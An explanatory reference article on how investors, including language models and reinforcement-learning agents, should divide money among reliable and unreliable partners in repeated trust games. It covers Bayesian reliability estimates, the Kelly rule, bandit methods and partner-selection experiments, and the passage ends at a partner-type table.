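# How AI agents divide resources among reliable and unreliable partners in repeated trust games

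## The trust game with one partner and with several

In a trust game, an investor starts with a sum of money and can send some of it to a partner. The experimenter multiplies the amount sent, and the partner decides how much of the larger sum to return, with no contract requiring repayment. Economists and psychologists have used the game since the late 1980s to study trust between people, and researchers now also give the investor's role to language models, AI systems that read and write text. The game is harder for the investor when there are several partners and only some repay reliably, because the investor has to learn which ones are reliable while already dividing money among them.

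AI agents that spend money or assign work for people face the same problem whenever suppliers, contractors or other agents differ in reliability and the AI agents see the result only after handing over the money or task. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), which discusses how agents should hand work to one another, proposes basing an agent's freedom of action on its reputation, with caps on transaction value for agents that have earned little trust.

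### One round, one partner

Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995), in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, gave the game its standard form, which they called the investment game:

1. The investor and the partner each receive $10. Neither knows who the other is. The investor chooses an amount between $0 and $10 to send.
2. The experimenter triples that amount and hands it to the partner.
3. The partner returns any part of the tripled sum, or nothing, and the game ends.

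Suppose the investor sends $6. The partner receives $18. If the partner returns $9, the investor finishes with $13 and the partner with $19. If the partner returns nothing, the investor finishes with $4 and the partner with $28. In general, an investor who sends S and gets back R ends up with 10 − S + R, and the partner ends up with 10 + 3S − R. (Many later versions give the partner no starting money. That takes $10 off the partner's total and changes nothing in the argument that follows.)

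Barrera and Buskens (2009), in *Third-Party Effects*, work out what two purely selfish players would do by starting from the last move. The partner loses a dollar for every dollar returned, so they return nothing, whatever the investor sent. The investor can foresee this. When R is zero, the investor's total is 10 − S, so they do best by sending nothing. Sending nothing and returning nothing is therefore the game's equilibrium, because neither player can do better by changing their own choice at any point. This outcome is wasteful, since the players leave with $20 between them when they could have had $40. Any return larger than the amount sent but smaller than the tripled sum would have left both better off.

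Berg and her colleagues excluded repeated play, contracts and threats of punishment so that none of these could explain any money the investors sent. Still, 30 of the 32 investors sent something, according to EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, a teaching summary of the experiment.

Two measures of a partner's reliability are the return rate and the defection rate. The return rate is the average share of the tripled sum that the partner sends back, and the investor breaks even when it is one third. The defection rate is the share of rounds in which the partner returns nothing. Partners can have the same return rate but different defection rates. A partner who gives back half every time and a partner who gives back everything in half the rounds and nothing in the others both have a return rate of 50%, but only the second ever defects. Papers also differ in what they divide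 the return by. *On the relational aspects of trust and trustworthiness* (Alberti, Conte and colleagues, 2024) divides it by the amount sent, so a partner who receives $30 from a $10 investment and gives back $15 scores 1.5, though the return rate is 50%.

### Why repetition changes the game

Barrera and Buskens describe two effects that become possible when the same two players meet repeatedly, learning and control. The investor learns something about the partner from past returns. The investor also has some control over the partner, because the investor can stop sending, which gives a partner who hopes for more money next round a reason to pay back in this one.

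Control can fail when both players know which round is the last. If it is round ten, that round is just a single game, and a selfish partner keeps everything. Both players can foresee this, so the partner gains nothing by behaving well in round nine either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to round one.

Trust can still arise if the investor thinks the partner might be honest, because a selfish partner then gains by acting honest for a while. Barrera and Buskens draw on a classic result in game theory that even a small proportion of honest partners in the population can sustain trust in the early rounds, with selfish partners exploiting it near the end. Experiments with people show a similar pattern, with trust dropping sharply only in the last few rounds.

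The other solution is to have no known last round. Suppose that after each round the game continues with probability d, and that the investor sends the full $10 every round until the partner first fails to return the agreed share, then never sends anything again (a rule called grim trigger). A partner who returns a share q of the $30 keeps 30(1 − q) dollars per round, or 30(1 − q)/(1 − d) in expectation over the whole game. A partner who keeps everything gets $30 once. Returning the agreed share is at least as good whenever d ≥ q, so a selfish partner will return half if there is at least an even chance of another round. Since the investor profits only if more than a third comes back, any continuation probability above one third allows an agreement that benefits both.

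All of this assumes that the partner cares about the future. A live partner, a person or a model who chooses freely, may well care. A scripted partner follows a rule or a probability that the experimenter fixed beforehand. If the script pays back 70% of the time no matter what, the investor can't change its behavior with threats or rewards and can only learn how it behaves. *Trust learning in the repeated trust game* (Duncan, Sganzerla and colleagues, 2025) pooled 68 studies with people as investors. Some of the scripts in these studies keep the return rate fixed, some let it vary within a range, and some adapt it, paying back more when the investor sends more. An adaptive script gives the investor some control over the returns, though the script still follows a formula.

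Results are harder to interpret with live partners than with scripted ones. Duncan and colleagues found that the amount investors sent fell more (or rose less) from the first round to the last with live partners than with scripted ones. They attributed this to endgame play, though the difference was barely statistically significant. A late drop in sending to a live partner may therefore be weak evidence of what the investor has learned. Scripted partners mostly avoid this problem, and they also let the experimenter compare the investor's behaviour with a known return rate.

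### Several partners, four formats

An investor who has several partners and gives up on one can send the money to another instead of keeping it. Experimenters have set up this choice in four main ways. To illustrate, an investor might have $10 per round and two partners: A, who returns half of what they receive, and B, who returns nothing.

The simplest format assigns a partner to each round, and the investor decides only how much to send. The investor meets A in some rounds and B in others, with a fresh $10 each time. Because the investor can't avoid either partner, the researcher gets a separate record for each and can see the amounts sent to B fall as B keeps returning nothing. But sending money to A never reduces what the investor can send to B. An investor who sends $8 to A and $3 to B in separate rounds might send B nothing if it had to divide a single $10 between them.

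Under partner choice, the partners compete, because the investor picks one of them each round and then decides how much to send. Alberti, Conte and colleagues (2020), in *How do we choose whom to trust?*, point out a drawback: the data show only which partner the investor trusts most. If the investor picks A, the researcher can't tell whether it trusts B almost as much or hardly at all. Over many rounds, though, partner choice is the best format for studying search. The investor normally sees a return only from the partner it picked, so the researcher can see whether it samples the others before settling on one, and whether it ever goes back to a partner after a betrayal (a defection in a round when the investor had trusted that partner).

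In a split allocation, the investor divides one endowment among several partners in the same round. The version that lets the investor keep some of the money is closest to the original game, and Cassar and Rigdon (2011), in *Trust and trustworthiness in networked exchange*, studied it with one investor and two partners. With a $10 endowment, the investor ends the round with 10 − S(A) − S(B) + R(A) + R(B), where S is the amount sent to each partner and R is the amount each returns. Each decision shows both how much the investor sends in total and how the investor divides it between the partners. The total is hard to interpret because an investor who sends $7 to A, sends $1 to B and keeps $2 may doubt both partners a little, dislike risk, or not feel very generous that day.

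Alberti and her colleagues removed this ambiguity in an experiment with people by requiring each investor to divide the whole endowment among five partners. Because the total was fixed, generosity could not raise it, and investors could only choose whom to trust with more. The researchers could then measure concentration, meaning how unequally an investor spread the money, from equal shares to everything for one partner. An investor who already knows the return rates and only wants money should give everything to the best partner, but most investors have to find out the rates first. The researchers also varied the endowment between 14, 15 and 16 units. Only 15 divides evenly by five, so with 14 or 16 even an investor who saw no difference between the partners had to treat at least one differently.

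When investors are forced to send their units, one who trusts all five partners and one who trusts none may both send three to each. An investor who would rather send nothing cannot show it, which matters a good deal in a study of how investors react to betrayal.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma and yes-or-no trust

Many studies of language models use a different game, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. With typical payoffs, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. Defecting earns a player more points whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Repeating the game can sustain cooperation for much the same reasons as in the trust game. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026) summarises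 an experiment in which Fontana and colleagues had three older models play 100 rounds against opponents that moved at random, some more likely to defect than others.

Results from the Prisoner's Dilemma carry over to trust games only in part. Both players can betray there, so a model that defects may be protecting itself or may want the 5 points, and the move alone doesn't show which. In a trust game, an investor who sends nothing isn't exploiting anyone. *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026) uses the name "trust game" for a tournament in which players cooperate or defect, as in a Prisoner's Dilemma. It compares the models with two simple rules, grim trigger and tit-for-tat. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move.

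Some experimenters also reduce the investor's own decision to a yes or a no. This hides how strongly the investor trusts the partner, since an investor who is barely convinced and one who is certain both answer yes. It also prevents the investor from testing the partner with a small amount first. In *Building trust*, Kartal, Müller and Tremewan (2021) had people play the same repeated game with and without intermediate steps. In their baseline version, an investor who sent nothing got 24 points. Low trust brought 32 points if the partner paid back and 20 if not; high trust brought 56 or 0. A small test thus risked 4 points and full trust risked 24. In theory, investors in the graded game start low and raise the stakes as long as the partner pays back, and this was also the most common pattern observed.

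Small steps do not always increase the two players' joint earnings. The graded game raised them in only one of four comparisons, where some computerised partners always defaulted and trust paid the investor relatively little. In the other three, most investors were willing to trust outright, and the option of testing their partner either made no difference or lowered joint earnings. Duncan and colleagues found no detectable difference between graded and yes-or-no games in how much investors changed their sending over time, but they compared studies that differ in many other ways, so this is weak evidence that the format is harmless.

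### How a language model plays

A program sends a language model the rules of the game as text, and the model replies with an amount. The program then calculates the partner's return, or gets it from a second model, and includes the outcome in the next prompt. Unless the experimenter adds memory, the prompt is the model's only record of earlier rounds.

In *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) had a set of now old models play the trust game. They told each model that it was in an experiment with an unknown player and had $10. The other player would receive three times whatever the model gave, and could then choose how much to return. They then asked the model how much it would give. In the repeated version, they began each later round by telling the model what it gave last round, what its partner received and returned, and what the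 model had left. They then reminded it that those earnings were gone and that it had $10 again. They also gave each model a character to play, with a name, a job and a family background, and counted how many answers stayed within the $10 to check that the model had understood the limit.

Studies set up and word the game differently, so differences in amounts between them may reflect the wording as well as the models. *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025) has the same pair of agents play seven rounds and requires each answer in a fixed machine-readable form, with a brief reason and a whole number. *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* (2026) starts the investor with $100, asks for a single number in square brackets, and describes the choice as investing with a "Banker", whereas Xie and colleagues describe it as giving money to another player.

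A bigger difference is whether the model plays the earlier rounds itself. In two studies, it instead receives information about past exchanges and makes single decisions. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, show the model a record of zero, three or ten past exchanges between the partner and other participants, then measure how much it sends. In a separate call, they ask how much it would expect back if it sent the full $10. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, give the model two partners. In their partner-choice task, one partner has returned a fair share in 8 of 10 past games and the other in 2 of 10. In their allocation task, the model has $100 to invest across a partner who returned half and a partner who returned nothing.

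Supplied records give the researcher tight control. Kumar and colleagues, for instance, could keep every number in the record the same and replace the person who decides the returns with a random device, which separates distrust of people from reluctance to gamble. But the investor plays no part in producing the evidence in a supplied record. In a game played round by round with a choice of partners, a model that drops a partner after one bad return usually sees no more of that partner's behavior, so it may never get evidence that the bad return was a one-off.

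## How the money should be divided

How well an investor divided money depends on what the partners were likely to return and what the investor wanted. The benchmark is therefore calculated from assumptions about both, and it changes with those assumptions.

Take two scripted partners, A and B, who are less predictable than the pair in the earlier example. In any round each of them either returns half of the tripled sum or returns nothing. A has repaid in 8 of 10 past rounds and B in 2 of 10, and the investor has $10. (The calculations with these partners are this reference's own. The rules behind them come from the works named along the way.)

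### What a dollar sent brings back

A partner who repays returns $1.50 for each dollar sent, so a partner who repays with probability p returns 1.5p dollars on average. Since a dollar kept is worth a dollar, sending is profitable only when p exceeds 2/3. Even a partner who repays in 60% of rounds loses the investor an average of ten cents per dollar sent.

*Towards Machines that Trust* (Nobandegani, Rish and Shultz, 2023) proves a general version of this rule for one partner. An investor who cares only about the average payoff should send everything if the product of the share returned, the probability of repayment (p) and the multiplier is above 1, and nothing if it is below 1. Amounts in between are never better, because every dollar sent has the same expected return. By the same reasoning, an investor with several partners should send everything to the one with the highest p, provided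 that p is above 2/3. The rule is very sensitive near 2/3, since that partner gets the whole endowment at 0.67 and none of it at 0.66.

### Estimating reliability from a record

The investor doesn't know p and must estimate it from the partner's record. Eight repayments in ten rounds suggest that p is 0.8, but a partner whose true repayment probability is 2/3 would repay at least eight times in ten rounds about 30% of the time.

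The usual solution is to start from a prior, which is what the investor expects of a partner before seeing that partner act, and to adjust it after every round. A uniform prior treats every repayment probability p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) explains how to update it. The investor keeps two counts for each partner, both starting at 1, and adds one to the first after a repayment and one to the second after a default. The estimate of p is the first count divided by the sum of the two. Statisticians call this Beta-Bernoulli updating, because the two counts define a beta distribution, a curve showing how plausible each value of p is. *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) proposed the same formula for rating traders on the internet.

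The estimate is 9/12, or 0.75, for A and 3/12, or 0.25, for B. A dollar sent to A brings back $1.13 on average, and a dollar sent to B brings back 38 cents. An investor who cares only about the average therefore sends all $10 to A and expects $11.25 back. The curve gives a 77% chance that A's true probability lies above the break-even point of 2/3, and about a 0.1% chance that B's does.

If A betrays the investor once, A's estimate falls to 9/13, or 0.69. A dollar still brings back $1.04, so the investor should still send everything. After a second betrayal the estimate is 9/14, or 0.64, and the investor should send nothing. B would have to repay 16 times in a row for its estimate to rise above 2/3.

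These numbers depend on the prior. An investor who has met many similar partners might start with counts of 9 and 1, expecting repayment nine times in ten. That investor would estimate A's chance of repaying at 17/20, or 0.85, and another betrayal would only lower the estimate to 0.81. So a researcher can't call it a mistake to keep sending after a couple of betrayals without knowing, or fixing, what the investor expected at the start. Russo and colleagues found in simulations that a uniform prior slows learning when better information about the options is available.

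### How much to risk

Sending all $10 to A leaves a one-in-four chance of ending the round with nothing. How much that matters depends on what happens to the money next.

Suppose the investor receives no new money, so that whatever remains after one round is the endowment for the next. Sending everything to A for ten rounds then leaves the investor with nothing 94% of the time, because a single default loses all the money. In the other 6% of cases, A repays every time and the investor ends up with $577, which is the only reason the average is as high as $32.47.

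Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, worked out how much a gambler in this position should stake. The Kelly rule maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, which makes the money grow as fast as possible in the long run. *Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation* (2026) gives the familiar form

f = p − (1 − p)/o

where f is the fraction of wealth to stake and o is the profit on each dollar staked if the bet succeeds. In the trust game a repaid dollar comes back as $1.50, so o is 0.5 and the formula simplifies to f = 3p − 2. Tijms (2022), in *The Kelly Model for gambling and investing*, derives it by writing down the long-run growth rate and finding the fraction at which it peaks. Here the growth rate is p·ln(1 + 0.5f) + (1 − p)·ln(1 − f). The second term falls without limit as f approaches 1, which is why the rule never stakes everything on a partner who might default.

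With p at 0.75, the Kelly investor sends 25% of the endowment to A.

| A's record | Estimate of p | Average return on $1 | Sent to maximise the average | Sent under the Kelly rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 repayments in 10 | 9/12 = 0.75 | $1.13 | $10.00 | $2.50 |
| One more betrayal | 9/13 = 0.69 | $1.04 | $10.00 | $0.77 |
| Two more betrayals | 9/14 = 0.64 | $0.96 | $0 | $0 |

Both investors stop at the same point, but the Kelly investor cuts the amount by more than two thirds after the first betrayal, when the other hasn't reacted at all. Small errors in the estimate also matter more under the Kelly rule. Using the raw 8 in 10 instead of 9/12 would raise the stake on A from 25% to 40%. (Uncertainty about p doesn't otherwise change the stake in a single round, because the expected logarithm depends only on the average estimate. Browne and Whitt, in *Portfolio choice and the Bayesian Kelly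 criterion*, published online in 2016, derive betting rules for gamblers who don't know the true probabilities.)

B gets nothing under the Kelly rule either. The rule does sometimes put money on a bet with an expected loss. In a horse race that Tijms works through, one horse returns only 97.5 cents per dollar on average but still gets 3.7% of the money, because it wins exactly when the other horses lose and so works as insurance. B doesn't provide this insurance, because B's repayments don't depend on A's.

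The Kelly rule doesn't suit most repeated trust games because it assumes that the investor can reinvest the winnings. Kelly noted that a gambler who could bet only one dollar a week and never reinvest should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest average return. Standard trust games likewise give the investor a fresh endowment every round. The endowment is $10 in the games of Xie and colleagues and *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents*, and 20 units in the multi-round task in *A Model of Risk and Mental State Shifts during Social Interaction* (2017). A bad round therefore can't shrink the next stake, so the natural benchmark is the rule that maximises the average return.

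The Kelly rule is still useful as a model of caution, because an investor might dislike ending a round with nothing, and the logarithm is one way to measure that dislike. According to *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2017), the logarithm describes someone more tolerant of risk than most people, so many people would send less than 25%. But the 25% limit applies only if the $10 is all the investor has. With another $10,000 in the bank, the rule would allow a stake of about $2,500 on A, so the investor should send the full $10. It is therefore hard to fault an investor for sending A any amount between $2.50 and $10, but no degree of caution can justify sending money to B.

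### Testing a partner with no record

Suppose a third partner, C, joins with no record at all. Under the uniform prior, the estimate for C is 1/2, so a dollar sent to C brings back 75 cents on average. An investor who looks only at the current round would never send C anything, and so would never find out whether C is better than A.

This is the bandit problem, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler faces several machines with unknown payout rates and learns about a machine only by playing it. Playing the best machine so far earns more now, but trying another may reveal a better one. A short-sighted gambler always plays the machine with the highest estimated payout rate. Russo and colleagues show how this can fail, using three machines that pay out with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. If the gambler starts with the worst machine and wins twice, the estimate for that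 machine rises well above the 0.5 estimated for the two untried machines. The gambler keeps playing it, the estimate settles near 0.7, and the gambler never tries the other two.

Suppose first that the investor can only send C the full $10 or keep it all. The first test of C costs $2.50 on average. If C repays, the estimated chance that C will repay again rises to 2/3, at which sending the money only breaks even. A second repayment raises the estimate to 3/4. Working backwards from the last round shows that the test is worth making only if the game has at least eight rounds, since with seven it loses about two cents on average.

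Sending smaller amounts changes this. If C's script repays at the same rate whatever the amount, sending $1 reveals as much as sending $10. The first test then costs 25 cents, and three rounds are enough to justify it. C has a one-in-three chance of repaying twice in a row, and if it does, sending $10 in the last round earns $1.25 on average. The ordinary bandit problem has no such cheap tests, so benchmarks taken directly from it will overstate the cost of testing in a trust game where the amount sent can vary.

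For games without a fixed end, the exact solution uses the Gittins index. An option's index is the success rate that a fully known option would need to be equally attractive, so it includes the value of what the player may learn. Russo and colleagues note that always choosing the option with the highest index is optimal when the options are independent and later rewards are discounted by a constant factor. *Gittens Index* (2019), a glossary entry whose title misspells the name, reproduces some values for a factor of 75%, which in a trust game can stand for a 75% chance of another round. (The entry treats the table's counts as actual plays, but they include one win and one loss from the prior.) An untried option under a uniform prior has an index of 0.6211. Keeping the money is equivalent to a known partner at 2/3, which is higher, so the investor shouldn't test C with the full endowment.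 After one repayment the index is 0.7465, and the investor should continue, even though the estimated repayment rate is only 2/3, the break-even point.

A longer game makes testing more worthwhile. *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds* (2019) proves that when players are very patient and their beliefs are normally distributed, an option's index approaches the highest average reward the option could plausibly have.

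Because the index is laborious to compute, researchers often use Thompson sampling instead, a method from 1933. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling with Infinite Action Spaces* (2025) describes it as choosing each option with the probability that it is the best one, given the evidence so far. In the trust game it works like this:

1. For each partner, draw one value of p at random from that partner's beta distribution, so that plausible values come up often and implausible ones rarely.
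2. Send the money to the partner with the highest draw.
3. Update that partner's counts with the result, and repeat.

Thompson sampling picks B over A in about one round in 220, and C over A in one round in four. Both currently look worse than A, but after ten rounds B is almost certainly worse, while C's reliability is still unknown. When the investor may also keep the money, the method can treat keeping it as a partner with p fixed at 2/3. Nobandegani and colleagues trained a simulated investor with a version of Thompson sampling that chooses how much to send.

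Thompson sampling doesn't take the length of the game into account. Russo and colleagues give the example of a gambler who is waiting for friends and has time for fewer plays than there are machines. That gambler should stay with the best of the first few machines. An investor with 5 rounds and 20 partners is in much the same position, so settling early on a decent partner may be a good strategy.

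### Partners who change, and partners who respond to the amount

So far a partner's p has been constant. If partners can change, recent rounds should count for more than old ones. Jøsang and Ismail do this with a forgetting factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies an observation's weight each time a newer one arrives. Suppose the factor is 0.9 and A defaulted in 2 of 10 rounds. If the defaults came in the first two rounds, the estimate of A's p is 0.79 and the Kelly share is 36%. If they came in the last two, the estimate is 0.66 and A should get nothing.

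Change also affects partners the investor has given up on. In the version that Russo and colleagues describe, the counts of every partner drift back towards the prior as time passes. If they move a tenth of the way each round, B's estimate climbs from 0.25 to 0.39 after twenty rounds without contact. The investor becomes less sure that B is bad, and so should test B again from time to time. Retesting helps less if partners change very quickly, because the result is out of date before the investor can use it.

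A partner's behavior may also depend on how much they receive, which undermines the case for small tests. Nobandegani and colleagues include partners who return a larger share of larger amounts. Suppose a partner repays half the time. When they repay, they return everything if the investor sent the full $10 endowment, and a proportionally smaller share if the investor sent less. The investor then gets back an average of $1.50 per dollar by sending $10, but only 75 cents per dollar by sending $5. An investor who starts small would wrongly conclude that investing in this partner loses money.

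Some partners may be honest only while little is at stake. Jøsang and Ismail recount how three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, built by rating each other favorably and making honest sales beforehand. One remedy in the paper is to give more weight to feedback from more valuable transactions. An investor in a trust game can do the same by treating ten repaid $1 tests as weak evidence that a partner would repay $10.

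### The last round, and caring about the partner

With a scripted partner, a known last round changes only the value of information. The investor can't use anything learned in that round, so it should stop testing and send everything to A.

A live partner may stop repaying at the end, in which case A's record overstates the chance that A will repay in the last round. Suppose the investor puts probability x on A having repaid only to keep the money coming, and otherwise expects A to repay with probability 0.75 as before. The last round is worth playing only if 0.75(1 − x) exceeds 2/3, which requires x to be below one in nine, so a fairly mild suspicion is enough to justify sending nothing. *A Model of Risk and Mental State Shifts during Social Interaction* reports that people invest and return substantial amounts in this kind of game, far from what pure selfishness would predict, so an investor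 facing people may reasonably put x quite low.

These calculations also assume that the investor cares only about their own money. But when a partner repays nothing, each dollar the investor loses gives the partner three, and the investor might value that gain. Suppose the investor values each dollar the partner keeps as much as w dollars of the investor's own money. Sending B a dollar costs the investor 62.5 cents on average and leaves B with $2.63, so it is worthwhile if w is above about 0.24. A moderately generous investor might therefore send money to a partner who rarely repays.

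The investor should still send B nothing when A is available, as long as w is below 1, meaning that the investor values their own dollar more than a partner's. A dollar sent to either partner becomes $3, but A returns more of it. This kind of generosity raises the total sent without changing who should receive it. Only a concern for how the partners fare compared with each other would justify giving B a share. Alberti and colleagues found a hint of such a concern in their five-partner experiment, where investors gave less to players who had earned more in an earlier game, though the investors may also have seen successful players as greedy.

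Experimenters can measure generosity separately with a dictator game, in which the partner cannot return anything, so whatever the investor sends is a gift. *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* includes a dictator game alongside its trust games.

### When an equal split makes sense

Many people divide money equally when they have several partners. Whether this is a mistake depends on what they know, and for someone who has the records of A and B, it is an expensive one.

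| Division of $10 | Average at the end of the round | Chance of ending with nothing |
|---|---|---|
| All to A | $11.25 | 25% |
| $2.50 to A, keep the rest | $10.31 | 0% |
| Keep everything | $10.00 | 0% |
| $7.50 to A, $2.50 to B | $9.38 | 19% |
| $5 to each | $7.50 | 19% |

The equal split earns $3.75 less per round on average than sending everything to A. It reduces the chance of ending with nothing only from 25% to 19%, and keeping some of the money reduces that chance far more. Dividing in proportion to the two estimates, with three quarters going to A and one quarter to B, also loses money on average. Kelly showed that betting in proportion to the probabilities is right when exactly one option pays out each time and the odds leave no margin for the house, as in an ideal horse race. That result doesn't apply here because the partners repay independently, so both or neither may repay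 in a given round.

An equal split makes more sense when the partners are equally good. If B's record were as good as A's, any division of the $10 would have the same average return, $11.25, but splitting it evenly would cut the chance of losing everything from 25% with a single partner to about 6%. Under the Kelly rule, the investor would send 24% of the endowment to each partner, or 48% in total, nearly twice what they would send to A alone. Alberti and colleagues likewise argue that, in their own game, an investor who dislikes risk and expects every partner to return the same fixed percentage should split equally.

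An equal split is also a good way to begin with strangers. If the investor must send its whole endowment to five untried partners, every division has the same average return, but one that includes all five produces five observations instead of one. An investor that can keep money can get the same information by sending $1 to each, at an average cost of $1.25. Equal splitting becomes harder to justify as the partners' records begin to differ. An investor that still splits equally after ten rounds with A and B has either learned nothing or is ignoring what it learned.

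Even before an investor knows which partners are reliable, concentrating the money can earn more than splitting it equally if partners return a larger share of larger amounts. Participants in the experiment by Alberti and colleagues did so. With 15 units to divide before the players had interacted, an equal split earned the investor 8.28 units on average, while giving everything to one partner would have earned 9.96. Both figures are well below 15, so an investor who was allowed to keep the money and wanted only money should have kept all of it.

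## Agents programmed to learn about each partner

Several researchers have written programs that learn how to treat a partner by playing many rounds. Because the programmer chose the learning rule, it is usually possible to trace why the program sent a particular amount.

### One partner

Nobandegani and colleagues pair one scripted partner with a simulated investor that chooses among eleven amounts, from nothing to the whole endowment in steps of 10%. The investor is given how much the partner returns when it repays, but not how often it repays. The investor keeps a separate pair of counts for each amount and chooses by Thompson sampling.

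They ran ten of these investors for 20,000 rounds each. When the partner returned half of the tripled sum half the time, each dollar sent brought back 75 cents on average, and the investors ended up sending nothing. When the partner returned everything half the time, each dollar brought back $1.50 on average, and the investors ended up sending everything. Both results match the all-or-nothing rule they had proved.

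A harder test used partners who repaid more often, and returned a larger share, when they received more. In the steepest version, sending the full endowment brought back $1.50 per dollar sent, sending 90% brought back 98 cents, and sending half brought back 9 cents. Sending everything was the only one of the eleven options that made a profit, and the investors found it. Keeping separate counts for each amount made this possible, because bad results from sending half didn't lower the estimate for sending everything. Separate counts also make learning slow, because the investors have to learn a repayment rate for each of the ten nonzero amounts, even if the partner repays at the same rate whatever the amount.

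Other programs use Q-learning, which needs no explicit estimate of the partner's reliability. The program keeps a table with a row for each situation and a column for each action. Each entry estimates the total reward that will follow from taking that action in that situation. After a round, the program updates the entry it used:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (reward + γ × best value in the next situation)

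The learning rate α sets how quickly new results replace old ones, and γ sets how much future rewards count. The program usually takes the action with the highest value but sometimes acts at random to keep exploring.

In *Decoding trust*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had two Q-learners play each other and swap roles every round. Each had one table for playing investor and another for playing partner, and the rows recorded what both players did last time. The investor sent everything or nothing, and the partner returned half the tripled sum or nothing.

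With a learning rate (α) of 0.1 and a discount factor (γ) of 0.9, trust falls at first because partners betray often and investors lose money. After about 100 rounds, so few investors are sending money that betrayal is no longer profitable, and partners start to repay. Investors then gradually start sending money again. In the end, the investor sends money after a repayment and withholds it after a betrayal, which keeps the partner repaying. None of this happens if α is high, because each new result overrides what the players learned from earlier ones, or if γ is low, because the players value future rounds too little.

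An investor can recover from a betrayal more easily in this model than in an ordinary trust game. The partner chooses between repaying and betraying even when the investor has sent nothing, and the investor's table records that choice. An investor that has stopped sending money can therefore see that the partner would have repaid, and start sending again. In an ordinary game, it would have to risk money to find out.

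Zheng and colleagues also arranged 50 players in a line, each playing with two neighbours. Players learned to treat each neighbour separately, so trusting one didn't imply trusting the other. But a player could trust both at once and so never had to choose between them.

### Many partners, met at random

Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) found much less trust in *Payoffs and perception mediate environmental feedback in an N-player trust game*. They simulated 240 investors and 120 partners, all Q-learners with fixed roles, and matched each investor with a random partner every round. The investor sent either one unit or nothing. At every multiplier tested, from 2 to 6, the investor sent the unit and the partner repaid in no more than about 21% of encounters on average.

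This caution was sensible at a multiplier near 3. Partners repaid about half the time, and an investor who weighs gains and losses equally needs them to repay two thirds of the time to break even. At a multiplier of about 5.4, partners repaid 47% of investments, and investors got back an average of 1.28 units for each unit they sent. Yet these investors sent money in only about a third of rounds.

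They also invested about as often after a betrayal as after a repayment (33% and 31% of rounds at the higher multiplier). Investors who gave losses only half the weight of gains invested more often, but the previous outcome again made little difference (69% after a betrayal and 68% after a repayment).

The way the program stores experience probably explains this. Last round's result almost always came from a different partner, so it is little help in judging the current one. Each investor also keeps a trust score for every partner, which starts at 0.5 and moves 5% of the way towards each new result. But the investor's table distinguishes only low, medium and high scores, with the boundaries at one third and two thirds. A partner has to betray the investor eight times in a row to drop from the starting score into the low band. As the two meet about once in 120 rounds, that takes roughly 960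 rounds even if the investor sends money at every meeting. A partner who repays about half the time will nearly always stay in the middle band. So although the investor keeps a separate score for each of the 120 partners, in practice it can't tell most of them apart.

Random matching also weakens the investor's control over the partner. In the two-player game of Zheng and colleagues, a partner who betrays an investor faces the same investor again immediately. With random matching, the partner moves on to other investors and probably won't meet the betrayed one again for a long time. The two models differ in other ways, so matching may not fully explain the gap in trust. Guo and colleagues leave partner choice to future work.

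### Choosing whom to play

In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019) let Q-learners choose their partners, though in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma rather than a trust game. At the start of each round, every agent sees what all the others did in their last game and picks one to play with, which cannot refuse. Each agent uses one neural network to learn whom to pick and another to learn how to play.

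When the program paired agents at random, they learned to defect. When agents could choose their partners, cooperation eventually became the norm, but at first the agents sought out reliable partners without treating them well. After about 2,500 training episodes, they had learned to pick partners who had cooperated in their last game and exploit them. Around episode 5,000, agents began to retaliate against exploiters. By episode 10,000, 90% of the chosen partners had cooperated in their last game, and by episode 15,000 most games ended in mutual cooperation, with most agents playing something like tit-for-tat.

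Concentration changed along the way too. Early on, agents crowded around the few cooperators. As more agents became worth picking, choices spread out.

An agent's last move turned out to be a poor guide to its strategy. When a tit-for-tat agent punishes a defector, its last move is a defection, so others avoid it in the next round. Agents that always cooperated were never avoided for this reason, and midway through training they earned the most, while the tit-for-tat agents kept defectors in check.

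Later work has repeated the basic result. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023) describes another experiment in which Q-learners used partner selection successfully in a changing environment. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) reports that agents can also learn the selection rule themselves, and that they settle on "out-for-tat", which means leaving a partner who defects.

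### Four partners of hidden type

*Partner-Specific Affective Precision in Social Active Inference* (Shah and Pashea, 2026) combines partner choice with a choice of how much to send. The agent has four scripted partners. In the partner-choice runs, it picks one each round and invests an amount a, between 0 and 5 of its 10 units. If the partner cooperates, the program triples the investment and splits the result evenly between the two, leaving the agent with 10 + 0.5a. If the partner defects, the agent has 10 − a. Investing the maximum leaves it with either 12.5 or 5, and it breaks even on average when the probability of cooperation is two thirds, as it was for A and B.

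Each partner has a type and a current stance towards the agent, both hidden. Together they fix the probability of cooperation:

| Type | Trusting | Neutral | Hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 95% | 80% | 55% |
| Reciprocator | 90% | 70% | 30% |
| Exploiter | 70% | 35% | 10% |
| Random | 60% | 50% | 35% |

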